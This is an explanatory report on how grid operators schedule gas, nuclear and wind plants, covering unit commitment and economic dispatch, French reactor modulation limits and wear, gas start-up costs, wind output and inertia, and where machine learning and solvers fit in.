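# Using AI to schedule gas, nuclear and wind generation, and the role of expert operators

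## How a power system decides which plants run

Power system scheduling means deciding, hour by hour, which of a grid's existing power plants run and how much electricity each produces. These decisions are the responsibility of a system operator, the organisation that keeps supply equal to demand and instructs the generators. In Ontario, where gas, nuclear and wind plants share a grid with hydroelectric dams, the system operator is the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO). In 2025 nuclear plants made up 32 per cent of Ontario's installed capacity but supplied 51 per cent of its energy. Gas plants made up 28 per cent of capacity and supplied 16 per cent of the energy, while wind made up 13 per cent of capacity and supplied 9 per cent. Much of the contrast between nuclear and gas comes from scheduling, because the reactors run most of the time and the gas plants run when the system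 needs them.

Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store next to nothing. A mismatch immediately changes the frequency of the alternating current, which in Britain should be 50 hertz (cycles per second). NESO, Great Britain's system operator, says in its guide *What is frequency?* that frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. NESO must routinely keep it within 0.5 hertz of the standard and aims for 0.2. When a power station fails, fast services have to replace the lost power, and one of them responds within half a second.

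Few power stations can start from cold that quickly, so most of the balancing happens in advance, based on forecasts. In *3 Questions* (Zewe, 2026), Priya Donti, who studies machine learning for power grids at MIT, explains that this is difficult because customers do not register their consumption beforehand and the weather makes wind and solar output uncertain. Schedulers therefore plan for net demand, which is demand minus the available wind and solar output. They also keep spare capacity, called reserve, ready in case a forecast is wrong or a plant fails.

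Three decisions determine which plants supply power. The first is which plants to build, which takes years. The second, unit commitment, is which generating units to switch on in each hour. System operators make most of these choices a day ahead because large plants need long notice. The third, economic dispatch, is how much each switched-on unit should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, and operators revise it every few minutes. In this report, scheduling means unit commitment and economic dispatch for a given set of plants. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC (2020), treats them as two stages of one process, in which operators plan the next day's dispatch and then dispatch the system in real time.

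In economic dispatch, the system operator ranks generators from the lowest to the highest cost of one more megawatt-hour and works up this list, called the merit order, until supply meets demand. FERC's *RTO in America* gives an example with three plants. Plant A can produce 600 MW at 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, plant B 300 MW at 100 dollars and plant C 150 MW at 150 dollars. At a demand of 500 MW, plant A runs alone. At 825 MW, plant A runs at full capacity and plant B supplies the other 225. At 975 MW, plant C supplies the last 75, and its 150-dollar cost sets the price that all three receive. Adding 200 MW of wind to the same grid cuts net demand to 775 MW, so plant C stays off and the price falls back to 100 dollars.

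### From the day-ahead schedule to the five-minute instruction

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia. Its market manual, PJM (2025), sets out the scheduling day almost to the minute.

Plant owners must submit their offers to PJM by 11:00 on the day before delivery. An offer may include a start-up cost, a no-load cost for every hour the unit is on, whatever its output, and a price for each additional megawatt-hour. Buyers submit bids for the electricity they want. PJM's software then searches for the cheapest set of units that covers the bids and the reserve without overloading the transmission lines. By about 13:30, PJM posts hourly schedules and prices, which are financially binding. Only about 5 per cent of energy transactions in US markets of this type take place later, in real time, according to a 2015 FERC figure.

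However, buyers may bid for more or less electricity than their customers will use. Owners can revise their offers until 14:15, and PJM then runs a second commitment, for reliability, against its own demand forecast. This run adds the units needed to meet the forecast while minimizing their start-up and no-load costs.

Further scheduling runs follow as forecasts change. PJM holds three of them at 9:00, 14:15 and 18:00, so that gas plant owners learn that PJM needs their plants before the deadlines for booking pipeline deliveries (11:00, 15:30 and 20:00). Some units are too slow even for the day-ahead timetable. PJM (2026) set out rules in June 2026 for scheduling these units before the day-ahead market when it forecasts an emergency.

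During the operating day, the programs plan over shorter periods. One looks two hours ahead and recommends units to start. Another recalculates, every five minutes, what each unit should produce eight to ten minutes later. It has to allow for the ramp rate, the speed at which a unit can change its output. For example, a gas unit running at 300 MW with a ramp rate of 5 MW a minute can reach anything from 275 to 325 MW in five minutes. If its last instruction was 310 MW, the program plans the following five minutes on the assumption that the unit will reach 310 MW. If the last instruction was 340 MW, the program plans from 325 MW, the most the unit can reach in that time.

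In this last stage, a PJM dispatcher enters several adjustments to the demand forecast, the program returns a solution for each, and generators receive instructions only from an approved solution. Approval can fail because of bad input data, a software fault or the sudden loss of a generator. Dispatchers also depart from the merit order when a transmission line is full, calling on a more expensive plant on the far side of the bottleneck. PJM does not operate the plants itself, so the owner of a scheduled unit can decline to run it. The owner then pays charges and, if PJM needed the unit for reliability, the refusal is recorded as a forced outage.

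In a utility that owns its plants, one company makes all of these choices. Southern Company has operated its subsidiaries' plants in the south-eastern United States as a single pool since the 1940s, and dispatches them at their actual variable cost (Southern Company, 2020). According to *Evaluating Options for Enhancing Wholesale Competition*, a report from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, generators in the pool do not bid. The company uses its own cost figures. Shift staff make the decisions within the day. Southern Company's job advertisement for a *Fleet Operations Coordinator* describes a team on rotating twelve-hour shifts that commits and dispatches the units while coordinating with the plants, the gas desk, the traders and the company's power coordination centre. It lists five or more years in power plant operations as "highly desirable".

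The two arrangements overlap. Utilities that own their plants and hold a local monopoly serve about 40 per cent of US customers, according to the Nicholas Institute. Some of these utilities also belong to organised markets, and in the central United States they make up most of those markets' members.

### The unit commitment problem

The merit order is nearly enough to schedule a single hour but not a whole day, because what a unit does at noon limits what it can do at six. In the three-plant example, plant C supplies the last 75 MW when demand is 975 MW. Suppose, going beyond FERC's example, that plant C has to switch off below a minimum stable output of 100 MW and must stay on for four hours once it has started. Plant B then has to come down to 275 MW to make room, which adds 1,250 dollars to the cost of the hour. If demand falls back to 825 MW for the next three hours, plant C must keep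 running and displaces 100 MW of cheaper output from plant B, at an extra 5,000 dollars an hour. A scheduler who looked only at the first hour would miss that further 15,000 dollars.

The unit commitment problem is to find the cheapest schedule for all hours together. Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, write it compactly as the sum of every unit's costs, subject to the balance of supply and demand and to each unit's own technical limits. Spelled out in a simple textbook form, the quantity to minimise is

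$$\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_{g}\big(c_g\,p_{gt}+n_g\,u_{gt}+s_g\,v_{gt}\big)+V\,e_t\Big]$$

Here $g$ runs over the units and $t$ over the hours. The output of unit $g$ is $p_{gt}$, and $u_{gt}$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Likewise $v_{gt}$ is 1 in an hour when the unit starts and $w_{gt}$ is 1 in an hour when it shuts down. The costs are $c_g$ for each megawatt-hour, $n_g$ for each hour on and $s_g$ for each start. The last term is a penalty: $e_t$ is unserved energy, demand that the schedule fails to meet, and $V$ is a large price on every megawatt-hour of it. The schedule must satisfy these constraints:

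- $\sum_g p_{gt}+e_t=D_t$. In every hour, output plus unserved energy equals net demand $D_t$.
- $\sum_g (P^{\max}_g u_{gt}-p_{gt})\ge R_t$. The units that are on have at least $R_t$ of unused capacity between them, as reserve.
- $P^{\min}_g u_{gt}\le p_{gt}\le P^{\max}_g u_{gt}$. A unit that is on stays between its minimum stable output and its maximum, and a unit that is off produces nothing.
- $|p_{gt}-p_{g,t-1}|\le r_g$ while the unit stays on. Output changes no faster than the hourly ramp rate.
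- $u_{gt}-u_{g,t-1}=v_{gt}-w_{gt}$. A unit that goes from off to on has started, and one that goes from on to off has shut down.
- $\sum_{\tau=t-U_g+1}^{t}v_{g\tau}\le u_{gt}$ and $\sum_{\tau=t-F_g+1}^{t}w_{g\tau}\le 1-u_{gt}$. A unit that started within the last $U_g$ hours is still on, and one that shut down within the last $F_g$ hours is still off.

Wind enters this version only through net demand. A model that allows curtailment, which means deliberately leaving available wind power unused, has a separate variable for wind output, capped at the forecast. Scheduling systems in use also include the transmission network, and PJM (2024) lists energy and reserve prices as outputs along with megawatts.

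The on/off choices make scheduling hard. If someone supplied the right ones, the rest would be a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is very large. Fritz and colleagues tested their method on a simplified model of the Irish power system with 51 thermal units. In one hour, 51 units allow $2^{51}$ combinations of on and off, about 2.25 quadrillion. Over the model's 72-hour horizon, the number of combinations has more than 1,100 digits. Minimum on and off times rule out a great many of these, but far too many remain for a computer to check one at a time. Tang (2026) notes in *Operations Research Meets AI* that unit commitment is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

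A solver uses bounds to avoid checking every combination. It first lets each $u_{gt}$ take any value between 0 and 1, as if a unit could be 40 per cent on. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and no real schedule can be cheaper than its solution, so its cost is a floor. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, fixing one $u_{gt}$ at 1 (on) in the first and 0 (off) in the second, and computes a new floor for each. Whenever a branch's floor is higher than the cost of the best complete schedule found so far, the solver drops that branch and every combination in it. As the search continues, the overall floor rises and the solver finds cheaper schedules.

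The solver can stop when the cost of the best schedule it has found is close enough to the floor. If that schedule costs 1,000,000 dollars and the floor is 997,500, no schedule that satisfies the constraints can save more than 2,500 dollars. The optimality gap, the excess over the best possible cost, is therefore about 0.25 per cent at most. Fritz and colleagues ran a commercial solver, Gurobi, to that tolerance on cases with 19,296 binary variables and 44,327 constraints each. The average case took about a minute and the hardest more than fifteen. A minute is acceptable for a single day-ahead plan, but solving time becomes a problem when a system operator wants hundreds of schedules for different forecasts and failures, or has a far larger network. Fast rules of thumb are a poor replacement. A greedy algorithm that Tang wrote for a unit commitment competition came out about 10 per cent above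 the best cost.

The guarantee applies only to the problem as written. The Irish test cases assume perfect foresight of demand and wind, and they leave out transmission lines. The equations can also be wrong. UnitCommitment.jl, the package used for the competition's "optimal" solutions, wrongly rejected a feasible schedule from Tang's greedy algorithm. Tang traced the rejection to inverted signs in a constraint, which came from a typo in a 2020 journal article and mattered only for units with a minimum running time of one period. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the constraints are correct.

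### Where AI comes in

AI does four jobs in this process. Forecasting models estimate the demand and wind output on which the schedule depends, using past and current data. A learned scheduler, meaning a machine-learning model trained to propose all or part of a unit commitment schedule, can speed up a solver by fixing the on/off choices that are nearly certain and leaving the doubtful ones to the search. Fritz and colleagues use it this way. Other models propose a complete schedule or dispatch, often followed by a repair step. *AI for Power Systems* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes such a design for economic dispatch, in which a model predicts each unit's output and a second step adjusts the outputs until they match demand and leave enough reserve. Language models can assist operators, the people on shift in the control room, by answering questions and summarising documents.

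These lists all leave out the conventional solver, which is optimisation software rather than machine learning. It has no training data. It calculates each schedule from the costs and limits it is given, and returns a bound with the answer. A trained model generalises from the cases it has seen, and its proposal has no such bound until someone computes one. The difference matters because a grid tolerates very little error. Donti told Zewe that people can usually correct a slightly wrong sentence from a language model in their heads, but a mistake of the same size in optimising a power grid can cause a large-scale blackout.

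## What gas, nuclear and wind plants can and cannot do

Someone has to give a unit commitment program each plant's start-up cost, minimum stable output and ramp rate. Some of these numbers hardly change, while others change over months as a reactor uses up its fuel, or within minutes as the wind drops. France is a useful case because its reactors vary their output far more than most countries' do. *Etude sur la modulation* (2026), by EDF, the state-owned company that runs the reactors, covers their limits and wear in detail. RTE, the French system operator, publishes yearly figures for every type of plant.

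The gas plant running costs and reactor limits in the table come from EDF, and the carbon figures are calculated from the efficiencies RTE gives. The nuclear fuel cost, the wind turbine response times and the remaining gas figures are typical engineering values, and individual plants can fall well outside them.

| | Combined-cycle gas | Simple-cycle gas | French reactor | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
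| Running cost per MWh | €90–105 | €140–170 | about €10, mostly fuel | near zero |
| CO2 from the plant per MWh | 340–400 kg | 500–670 kg | none | none |
| Time to start | about 1 hour warm, 3–4 hours cold | 10–30 minutes | usually 12–24 hours, after a stop of at least 24 hours | minutes, if the wind is blowing |
| What a start costs | fuel, wear on two kinds of turbine | fuel, wear on one turbine | water, chemicals, staff time, risk of delay | almost nothing |
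| Minimum stable output | 40–50% | 40–50% | 20%, higher late in the fuel cycle | practically none |
| Ramp rate | 2–4% a minute | 8–12% a minute | 30–40 MW a minute, about 3% | down within seconds to minutes, up only as far as the wind allows |
| Main cause of unavailability | maintenance, breakdowns, lack of gas | maintenance, breakdowns, lack of fuel | refuelling and maintenance | too little wind |

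A running French reactor can change its output about as fast as a combined-cycle gas plant and can reduce it further, but unlike the gas plant, it can't switch off for the night.

### Why a reactor cannot stop for one night

EDF calls it modulation when it runs a reactor below its available power, or stops it, to suit the power system or save fuel. The mildest form is frequency control, in which a reactor runs at about 92 per cent of its power and moves up or down by as much as 80 MW. To absorb a larger surplus, a reactor can go down to as little as 20 per cent. The usual rate is 30 MW a minute for 900 MW-class reactors and 40 MW a minute for bigger ones, so a 900 MW reactor takes 24 minutes to go from full power to 180 MW. Below 20 per cent, some control systems can no longer run automatically. If all the reactors are at their minimum and still produce too much, EDF has to disconnect some,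 and a stop in the middle of a fuel cycle lasts at least 24 hours.

EDF attributes this minimum to the neutron control of the core. The best-known difficulty of that kind is xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it comes from another by-product, iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon in under seven hours. Xenon disappears in two ways. It decays, more slowly than the iodine, or it absorbs a neutron and turns into a harmless form. Choudhury, Davidson and Tynan (2025), in *Physics-Informed Unit Commitment Framework for Nuclear Reactors*, describe the process with two equations:

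$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\gamma_I\Sigma_f\phi-\lambda_I I$$

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\gamma_X\Sigma_f\phi+\lambda_I I-\lambda_X X-\sigma\phi X$$

Here $I$ and $X$ are the concentrations of iodine and xenon, and $\phi$ is the neutron flux, which is proportional to the reactor's power. $\Sigma_f$ converts the flux into a rate of fission, and the two $\gamma$ terms are the amounts of iodine and xenon that each fission yields. The $\lambda$ terms are decay rates, and $\sigma$ measures how readily xenon absorbs neutrons. At constant power, gains and losses balance. When the reactor stops, $\phi$ drops to zero and so does the last term, because there are no neutrons left for the xenon to absorb. The iodine already in the core keeps decaying into xenon, so the xenon concentration climbs for several hours before it starts to fall.

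A reactor can restart only once the xenon's effect has dropped below the core's spare reactivity. Reactivity measures how far the core is from a chain reaction that just sustains itself, and a core with fresh fuel has plenty to spare. For a reactor based on the Westinghouse AP1000, which produces about 1,000 MW, Choudhury and colleagues calculate a wait of at least 26 hours when it is 100 days into its fuel cycle. EDF's 24 hours is of the same order, although it is an operating rule for different reactors. If a reactor only reduces its power, the xenon peak is smaller because the remaining neutrons keep removing xenon. This is a strong reason to run a reactor at 20 per cent through a short surplus rather than stop it.

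Stopping a reactor also makes its return to full power less certain. A reactor that stays connected to the grid gets back to full power in 30 minutes to an hour. One that has stopped takes at least six hours, and usually 12 to 24, to reconnect after the decision to restart. In 2024, EDF stopped reactors 74 times to balance supply and demand. The reactor came back about a day late after three of these stops and about six hours late after four others. These delays matter because reactors are restarted when demand is rising. They are more likely when several reactors on one site stop together, because the reactors share limited supplies of steam and purified water. EDF considers the risk significant once the nuclear output it has to supply falls below about 18 to 20 GW.

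### How the limits change between refuellings

Reactor operators dissolve boron, another neutron absorber, in the cooling water to offset the extra reactivity of fresh fuel, and remove it gradually as the uranium depletes. They also adjust the boron level during power changes by injecting borated or fresh water. Late in the cycle there is little boron left, so a given volume of fresh water removes much less of it. EDF therefore has to raise a reactor's minimum output in the last third of the cycle.

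EDF can also run a reactor for up to about 60 days past the natural end of its cycle, but it schedules no power changes during this extension. A reactor that stopped then for a 24-hour dip in demand would not reconnect until 12 hours after the dip ended. It would then take 6 to 24 hours to reach full power, compared with less than three hours normally. Between three and eight French reactors are in this state at any time, depending on the season. Others have to hold their power steady for tests and maintenance, which take about four weeks per reactor each year. This is equivalent to four reactors being permanently unable to vary their power. Reactors that have just been refuelled also have to wait, sometimes for weeks, until staff have tested the position of the control rods before they can vary their power.

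A reactor's flexibility depends on its design, as Dupré and Grossetête (2026) explain in *The OAPS solution*. They work for the reactor builder Framatome, which is developing software to help operators change power, so they have a product to promote, but the control systems they describe are long established. In the basic design, one group of strongly absorbing control rods regulates the coolant temperature. Moving these rods distorts the distribution of power between the top and bottom of the core, and operators have to compensate with boron, which takes 5 to 15 minutes to work. In theory, such a reactor can change its power by 1 to 2 per cent a minute early in the cycle, but by only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a minute 80 per cent of the way through. Of the 57 French reactors, 49 have a second group of weaker "grey" rods, which disturb the core less and allow changes of up to 5 per cent a minute.

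Most pressurised-water reactors outside France have the basic design or something like it. According to RTE, their owners mostly built them to run at a constant level. US reactors have for years averaged more than 90 per cent of their maximum possible output. The French fleet produced 373 TWh in 2025, or roughly 68 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The gap partly reflects longer outages for inspection and a power system in which nuclear supplies 68 per cent of all generation, so it doesn't mean that French reactors are badly run. Where nuclear has a small share, other plants can adjust their output instead. Even newer designs have limits. Choudhury and colleagues describe a typical limit for the AP1000 of one cycle a day, from full power to half and back.

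A scheduler can treat a reactor's output as fixed if it runs at steady power, but it needs up-to-date information about the core to schedule a flexible one. *FissionReady* (2026), which deals with small reactors that power data centres, describes an extreme case, a small pressurised-water reactor in which the reactivity available for following demand shrinks from 5,500 pcm (hundred-thousandths) at the start of the operating cycle to about zero at the end. This margin also depends on the previous day's changes in output, because the xenon left over from them uses up part of it.

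### What the fuel in the core is worth

When a gas plant burns less today, its operator buys less gas. A reactor's fuel is already in the core and has to last until the next refuelling, which EDF carries out every 12 to 18 months. EDF often schedules refuelling so that as many reactors as possible run through the winter. Some reactors then don't have enough fuel to run at full power until they are refuelled, so EDF has to choose the hours in which to reduce their output.

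Suppose a 900 MW reactor has enough fuel for 300 days at full power but will not be refuelled for 320 days. It has to forgo 20 days of output, or 432,000 MWh, and it loses the least revenue by doing so when electricity is cheapest. If that covers all the hours when the price is below 25 euros per MWh, generating an extra megawatt-hour in one of them would use fuel that could have generated one worth about 25 euros later. The reactor therefore belongs in the merit order at 25 euros, even though its fuel costs about 10. EDF calculates a value of this kind and uses it to place each such reactor in the merit order from day to day. The value changes with events. In this example, an unexpected three-week breakdown would save more than enough fuel to make up the shortfall, and the reactor could go back to running whenever the price covered its ordinary costs.

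A reactor can also reach its planned refuelling date with too much fuel left. For safety reasons, EDF may not refuel a reactor more than about 40 days before the natural end of its cycle, because the next core would then hold too much energy. EDF may therefore have to keep a reactor that has modulated heavily running when prices are low, or postpone its refuelling and disrupt the maintenance teams' plans. This is rare so far. In 2024 the limit delayed one refuelling, at Saint-Alban 1, by a day.

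### How much French reactors modulate, and what it does to them

Modulation, the energy that available reactors did not produce, rose from 15 TWh in 2019 to 30.9 TWh in 2024, according to EDF. It reached 33 TWh in 2025, and the company projects 42.5 TWh for 2028. Saving fuel accounted for 18 TWh of the 2024 total, and nearly 13 TWh came from hours when electricity prices did not cover the reactors' running costs.

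EDF describes the increase in modulation in 2025 as 10 per cent, but its own table implies about 7, and RTE puts the 2025 volume at around 30 TWh, much the same as the year before. Starting the comparison in 2019 also makes the trend look more unusual than it is, because modulation exceeded 50 TWh in 1994, when France had more nuclear capacity than it could use. The daily pattern is new, though. In 2000 the reactors reduced output mainly at night. By 2024 they also reduced it between about 11:00 and 17:00, when solar output peaks, and by more than at night. Reactors also stop completely more often than they did.

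EDF finds that most of the strain falls on the secondary circuit, which carries steam to the turbine and returns water to the steam generators. Its engineers designed the reactors so that the temperature of the primary circuit, which passes through the core, changes little with power. The turbine, the feedwater pumps and the electrical generator undergo larger swings. Stops and restarts fatigue the turbine's heavy parts, and long periods below 60 per cent power erode the feedwater pumps and the small turbines that drive them.

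EDF also analysed operating data going back to 1990 and found no link between modulation and the stress corrosion that shut many of its reactors in 2022. Chinon B3, which had run at constant power for several cycles, had a corrosion defect, while Blayais 2, which had modulated, had none. Deep power reductions add little to the wear on the mechanisms that move the control rods. In 2025 deposits built up unexpectedly fast in the steam generators of several reactors that had modulated a lot, but EDF has not established that modulation was the cause.

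EDF's estimates of the cost of modulation vary in quality. Inspecting the turbines' steam inlet valves every six years instead of every ten would cost about 30 million euros a year across the fleet, and additional wear on generators would cost 1.5 to 3.75 million a year. EDF reaches a much larger figure, 280 million a year, by assuming that routine maintenance rises by 10 per cent. It also lists about 1.4 billion euros for new low-pressure turbine sections on 13 units. That programme was already planned, and each replacement adds 30 to 40 MW of capacity, so not all of that cost should be attributed to modulation.

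EDF has a commercial interest in all this. It proposes speeding up the electrification of heating, transport and industry, which would increase demand for its electricity. The energy regulator, CRE (2026), notes that the thresholds for taxing EDF's nuclear revenue take the fleet's full production costs into account, so the company stands to gain if the state recognises higher costs. According to Boursorama's *La rentabilité d'EDF affectée par les canicules et les prix bas* (2026), EDF expects lower profitability this year because of low prices and heatwaves. But modulation also earns money by moving output to hours when electricity is worth more, and CRE (2026) counts that value separately in its method for calculating the fleet's revenue.

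Outside opinion supports EDF's finding that modulation causes wear more than it supports EDF's cost estimates. Henri Wallard told L'Express (2026) that experience with nuclear submarines had long ago shown that modulation causes wear, but that it was not a major safety problem. Le Figaro (2026) cites an estimated cost of 4 billion euros a year for the whole power system. This figure assumes stagnant demand and growing wind and solar output, and it includes surplus electricity as well as wear, so it can't be used to check EDF's maintenance estimates. I would treat EDF's totals as provisional but its mechanical findings as credible, particularly since several of them suggest the problem is limited.

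Reactors produce less than they could mainly because of refuelling and maintenance, not modulation. RTE estimates that refuelling and routine maintenance reduced the French fleet's output by about 80 TWh in 2025, and the ten-yearly safety inspections by another 27 TWh. Environmental limits, such as those on river temperature, reduced it by less than 1 TWh, but they can matter a good deal in a particular week, so the annual figure is of little use to someone scheduling that week. Power Technology's *Extreme heat impacts French nuclear* (2026) reports that EDF temporarily closed three reactors during a heatwave in July 2026 and warned that it might reduce output at seven more. By August the capacity unavailable because of heat and drought had reached a record, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : le parc français bat son record de puissance indisponible* (2026), although EDF called the effect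 on its nuclear production very small.

### Two kinds of gas plant

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant then releases the exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. RTE gives efficiencies of 30 to 40 per cent for simple-cycle plants and 50 to 60 per cent for combined-cycle plants. Burning gas releases about 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. For each megawatt-hour of electricity, a simple-cycle plant at 35 per cent efficiency therefore emits about 570 kilograms, and a combined-cycle plant at 55 per cent emits about 360.

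The efficiency also lowers the running cost. Gas makes up 58 per cent of EDF's costs for a combined-cycle plant that runs 4,500 hours a year, and carbon allowances make up another 27 per cent. But the steam side has thick metal parts that have to warm up slowly. Simple-cycle turbines therefore suit short peaks, when paying 50 or 60 euros more per megawatt-hour for an hour or two is cheaper than starting a larger plant.

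Some gas plants cannot freely adjust their output to the needs of the power system. RTE estimates that about 7 of the 16.4 TWh that French plants generated from gas in 2025 came from plants that run mainly to supply heat or use up industrial gases. Two combined-cycle units at Dunkirk, which burn waste gas from a steelworks, run continuously at about 80 MW each. They can raise their joint output to almost 800 MW when prices justify it, but a scheduler has to treat about 160 MW of that as always running.

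### What repeated starts cost

A turbine heats up by hundreds of degrees at every start and cools after every stop, so its metal expands and contracts unevenly and small cracks grow. A start also burns fuel before the unit delivers any power. The owner pays these costs once per start, so they are highest relative to output at a plant that starts often and runs briefly.

EDF's four combined-cycle units, with 1,950 MW between them, have moved a long way in that direction:

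| Year | Output (GWh) | Starts requested | Output per start (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,931 | 125 | 71 |
| 2023 | 6,041 | 243 | 25 |
| 2024 | 2,185 | 181 | 12 |
| 2025 | 2,617 | 359 | 7 |

EDF says the number of starts doubled in 2025. That is correct compared with 2024, but the increase from 2023 was closer to 50 per cent. The fall in output per start is more informative. At an illustrative cost of 30,000 euros per start, starts would have added about 40 cents to each megawatt-hour in 2022 and more than 4 euros in 2025.

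At its Blénod plant, EDF had to replace the gas turbine after 11,000 hours of use, half the 22,000 it had expected. EDF offers this only as an example, and one turbine doesn't establish a rate of wear. But its first estimates point to a doubling of maintenance budgets for its flexible gas and hydroelectric plants, and it planned a separate study of the gas fleet for the first half of 2026. If the start-up cost in the scheduling software still dates from the years when these units ran for days at a time, the software will start them too often. The next section covers how much changing that cost alters the cheapest schedule.

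### Gas from the pipeline

A gas plant usually keeps no fuel on site and burns gas as it arrives, whereas a reactor has more than a year's fuel in its core. A 400 MW combined-cycle unit at 55 per cent efficiency burns gas containing about 730 MWh of heat every hour. The gas already in the pipeline can cover a sudden increase in demand for a while, but the pressure then drops, and a turbine needs a minimum pressure to run. Replacement gas moves at only a few tens of kilometres an hour, so plants have to book gas by set deadlines, and PJM times some of its scheduling runs around them.

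A gas plant's fuel supply also depends on its transport contract. An owner who has paid for firm transport has a right to pipeline capacity. One with a cheaper, interruptible contract may lose it when households need the gas for heating, which is often when electricity demand is high too. Several plants that look independent in a schedule may depend on the same pipeline, and in severe cold both the gas supply and the plants themselves can fail.

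A plant that burns oil doesn't depend on a gas pipeline, because it can store its fuel in a tank. Ten of EDF's thirteen simple-cycle turbines burn fuel oil. They cost about 250 to 350 euros per megawatt-hour to run, roughly twice as much as the three that burn gas.

### What the wind allows

Wind has no fuel to save. Once a farm exists, one more megawatt-hour costs next to nothing, and wind goes to the front of the merit order. The limit is the power in the moving air:

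$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,C_p\,v^3$$

A wind turbine's output is proportional to the density of the air, the area its blades sweep, the share of the wind's energy it captures, and the cube of the wind speed. At moderate speeds, a wind 10 per cent weaker than forecast therefore cuts the power by 27 per cent. A typical turbine produces nothing below about 3 metres a second and reaches its maximum at about 12, above which the blades turn to let the excess wind past. At about 25 metres a second it shuts down to prevent damage, so a storm can take a wind farm from full output to zero.

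Over a year, wind farms produce far less than their capacity would allow. French onshore wind farms produced 21.4 per cent of their theoretical maximum in 2025, which RTE calls exceptionally low and attributes mainly to weak winds. The commercial offshore farms already running at the start of the year reached 38.8 per cent. Averages like these help with planning investments, but tomorrow's schedule depends on the forecast for each hour and how far off it might be.

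A wind turbine can reduce its output within seconds by turning its blades, and it has no minimum running time or fuel to use up. It can only increase its output to the level the wind allows at that moment. A farm with 100 MW of available wind can hold upward reserve by running at 90 MW, but it then loses 10 MWh of generation every hour, and the reserve disappears if the wind drops. French onshore wind farms lost about 1.3 TWh to curtailment in 2025, over a third more than in 2024. Most of this curtailment occurred when prices were negative and producers had to pay to deliver electricity.

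Whether a wind farm responds to such prices has depended as much on its contract as on its equipment. Many older French contracts paid producers for every megawatt-hour whatever the market price, so producers had no reason to stop. But since January 2026, wind and solar plants of more than 10 MW have had to offer their available flexibility to RTE. When many farms stop or restart quickly at the same moment, they can disturb the grid's frequency, so French rules adopted in December 2025 aim to smooth these shutdowns and restarts.

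Wind also does less than gas and nuclear plants to keep the grid stable in the first seconds after a fault. The heavy rotors of conventional plants turn in step with the grid's frequency. When a power station fails, the remaining rotors slow slightly and release some of their kinetic energy, which gives other plants time to respond. Engineers measure this inertia with a constant $H$, the number of seconds for which a machine could supply its rated power from that stored energy alone. EDF reproduces average values from ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, of 5.9 seconds for nuclear, 4.2 for gas and zero for wind. Wind turbines have heavy rotors too, but most connect through power electronics that separate the rotor's speed from the grid's frequency.

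After a sudden loss of supply $\Delta P$, the frequency initially falls at the rate

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right|=\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $S$ the total capacity of the plants that are running. Suppose that a grid cut off from its neighbours has 50 GW running and loses 3. With an average $H$ of 4.4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.34 hertz in the first second if nothing responds. With 1.7 seconds it falls by 0.88, close to the limit of 1 hertz per second that European operators work to. Those two values of $H$ are not arbitrary. They are the levels that the European system as a whole reached in the worst 5 per cent of hours in 2019 and that ENTSO-E projects for 2030 in one of its scenarios. The connected European grid has so much capacity running that even the lower value is safe. The danger arises if a fault splits it into pieces. ENTSO-E's early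 studies recommend at least 2 seconds for each country, and in EDF's simulation of a future year France falls short in about 200 hours.

Voltage is a more local problem. Most French wind farms connect to the lower-voltage distribution network and can do little for the high-voltage lines, which is one reason RTE sometimes requires reactors to keep running. EDF would like payment for the inertia its reactors provide, so it would benefit if inertia appeared scarce. Wind's contribution need not be zero, because power electronics with "grid-forming" controls can support frequency and voltage much as a conventional generator does, provided that the installation has energy in reserve, either in a battery or by running its turbines below their available output.

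## What the software is told to optimise

A plant's limits determine which schedules are possible. The solver picks the possible schedule with the lowest total cost, which is called the objective. People decide which effects of a schedule count towards that cost and what price to put on each. Turbine wear and carbon dioxide emissions have no common unit, so the solver can trade one off against the other only after someone has priced both.

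A gas plant's fuel cost is easy to determine because its owner buys gas at a market price. For a reactor, the fuel price may be an estimate of the revenue the uranium could bring in if it were used later in the year. The cost of starting a plant includes the fuel used and a rough estimate of the wear on the plant. The cost of carbon emissions depends on a tax or permit market, and in many places it is zero.

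Unserved energy has no market price, so the modeller has to choose one. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, charge 12,533 dollars per megawatt-hour in a model of the Irish system. The most expensive start in that model costs about 46,000 dollars, less than the charge for four megawatt-hours of unserved energy. This price can change how well a scheduling method scores. When they ignored unserved energy, a simple rule that switches units on in merit order was 1.6 to 7 per cent above the best cost, but when they priced it, the gap was 10 to 24 per cent.

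Wear is harder to price well. PJM lets owners add default amounts for minor maintenance and operating costs to their offers. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) gives the defaults since January 2026 as $1.77 per megawatt-hour for combined-cycle gas plants and $5.57 for simple-cycle ones. Because this charge rises with output, it adds up to far more for a plant that runs for a week without stopping than for one that starts every day and runs for three hours, although the second plant may well wear faster. To discourage unnecessary starts, the owner has to include the wear they cause in the start-up cost.

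### Costs and hard constraints

A solver looks for the cheapest schedule that satisfies every hard constraint, however much those constraints add to the cost. EirGrid and SONI, the system operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland, need at least seven conventional units running on the island at all times to keep the grid stable. According to their *Review of Recommended Values for Scheduling and Dispatch Policy Parameters 2027* (2026), a constraint in the scheduling process enforces this minimum. The seventh unit therefore stays on even when wind could replace it at no cost.

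If no schedule satisfies every hard constraint, the solver returns no schedule, but the control room still needs one. Modellers therefore often let the schedule break a constraint in return for a high penalty. Allowing unserved energy, for example, relaxes the rule that supply must equal demand. Pramita and O'Sullivan also allow surplus output, at a penalty of 500 dollars per megawatt-hour.

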